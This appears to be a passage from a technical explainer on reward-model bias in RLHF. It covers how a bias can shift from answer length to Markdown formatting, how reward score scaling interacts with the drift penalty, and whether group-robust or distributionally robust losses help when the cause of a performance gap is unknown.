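Any fixed test set can miss reward bias substitution, so the grid should also include results from best-of-N selection or policy training. Those results should cover more than length. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a language model with an existing length correction at its published strength, its answers shrank to 138 tokens, but its length-adjusted rate of Markdown formatting rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under ordinary DPO.

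The results of policy training also depend on the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward model's scores by a factor has the same effect on the trained policy as dividing the drift penalty by that factor. Minimax training often shrinks the margins between responses. A language model trained on these smaller margins with the same penalty will change less, and may look less biased for that reason alone. A fair comparison therefore uses language models that have drifted equally far from the starting model. Best-of-N selection avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, but for the same reason it can miss a bias that has weakened without disappearing.

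### When the cause is unknown

Sometimes a developer finds a gap but can't explain it. Alloula and colleagues argue that it may then be better not to use these methods, since irrelevant groups tended to make their classifiers slightly worse.

Minimax training on the wrong groups leaves the badly served group no better off than doing nothing would, and the falling worst-group loss can make the problem look solved. In the invented dataset, a developer who grouped by annotator would see two nearly equal losses, but the length bias would be almost as strong as before.

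A developer who still wants some protection could use a robust loss without groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons to minimize loss on the worst dataset within a set distance of the training data. Scores on RewardBench improved as the distance increased to 0.2 and fell beyond that. On the reasoning tasks, one subset improved by 23.4%, but three others improved by only 2 to 6%.

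These results come from actual reward models, so they count for more than most of the evidence on partitions. But a loss of this kind gives extra weight to the pairs that are hardest for the model, whether they come from a neglected group or have wrong labels. Average loss is the better default until the developer knows why those pairs are hard. The developer can find out fairly quickly by reading a few hundred of the pairs with the highest held-out loss, which may also suggest the missing partition.
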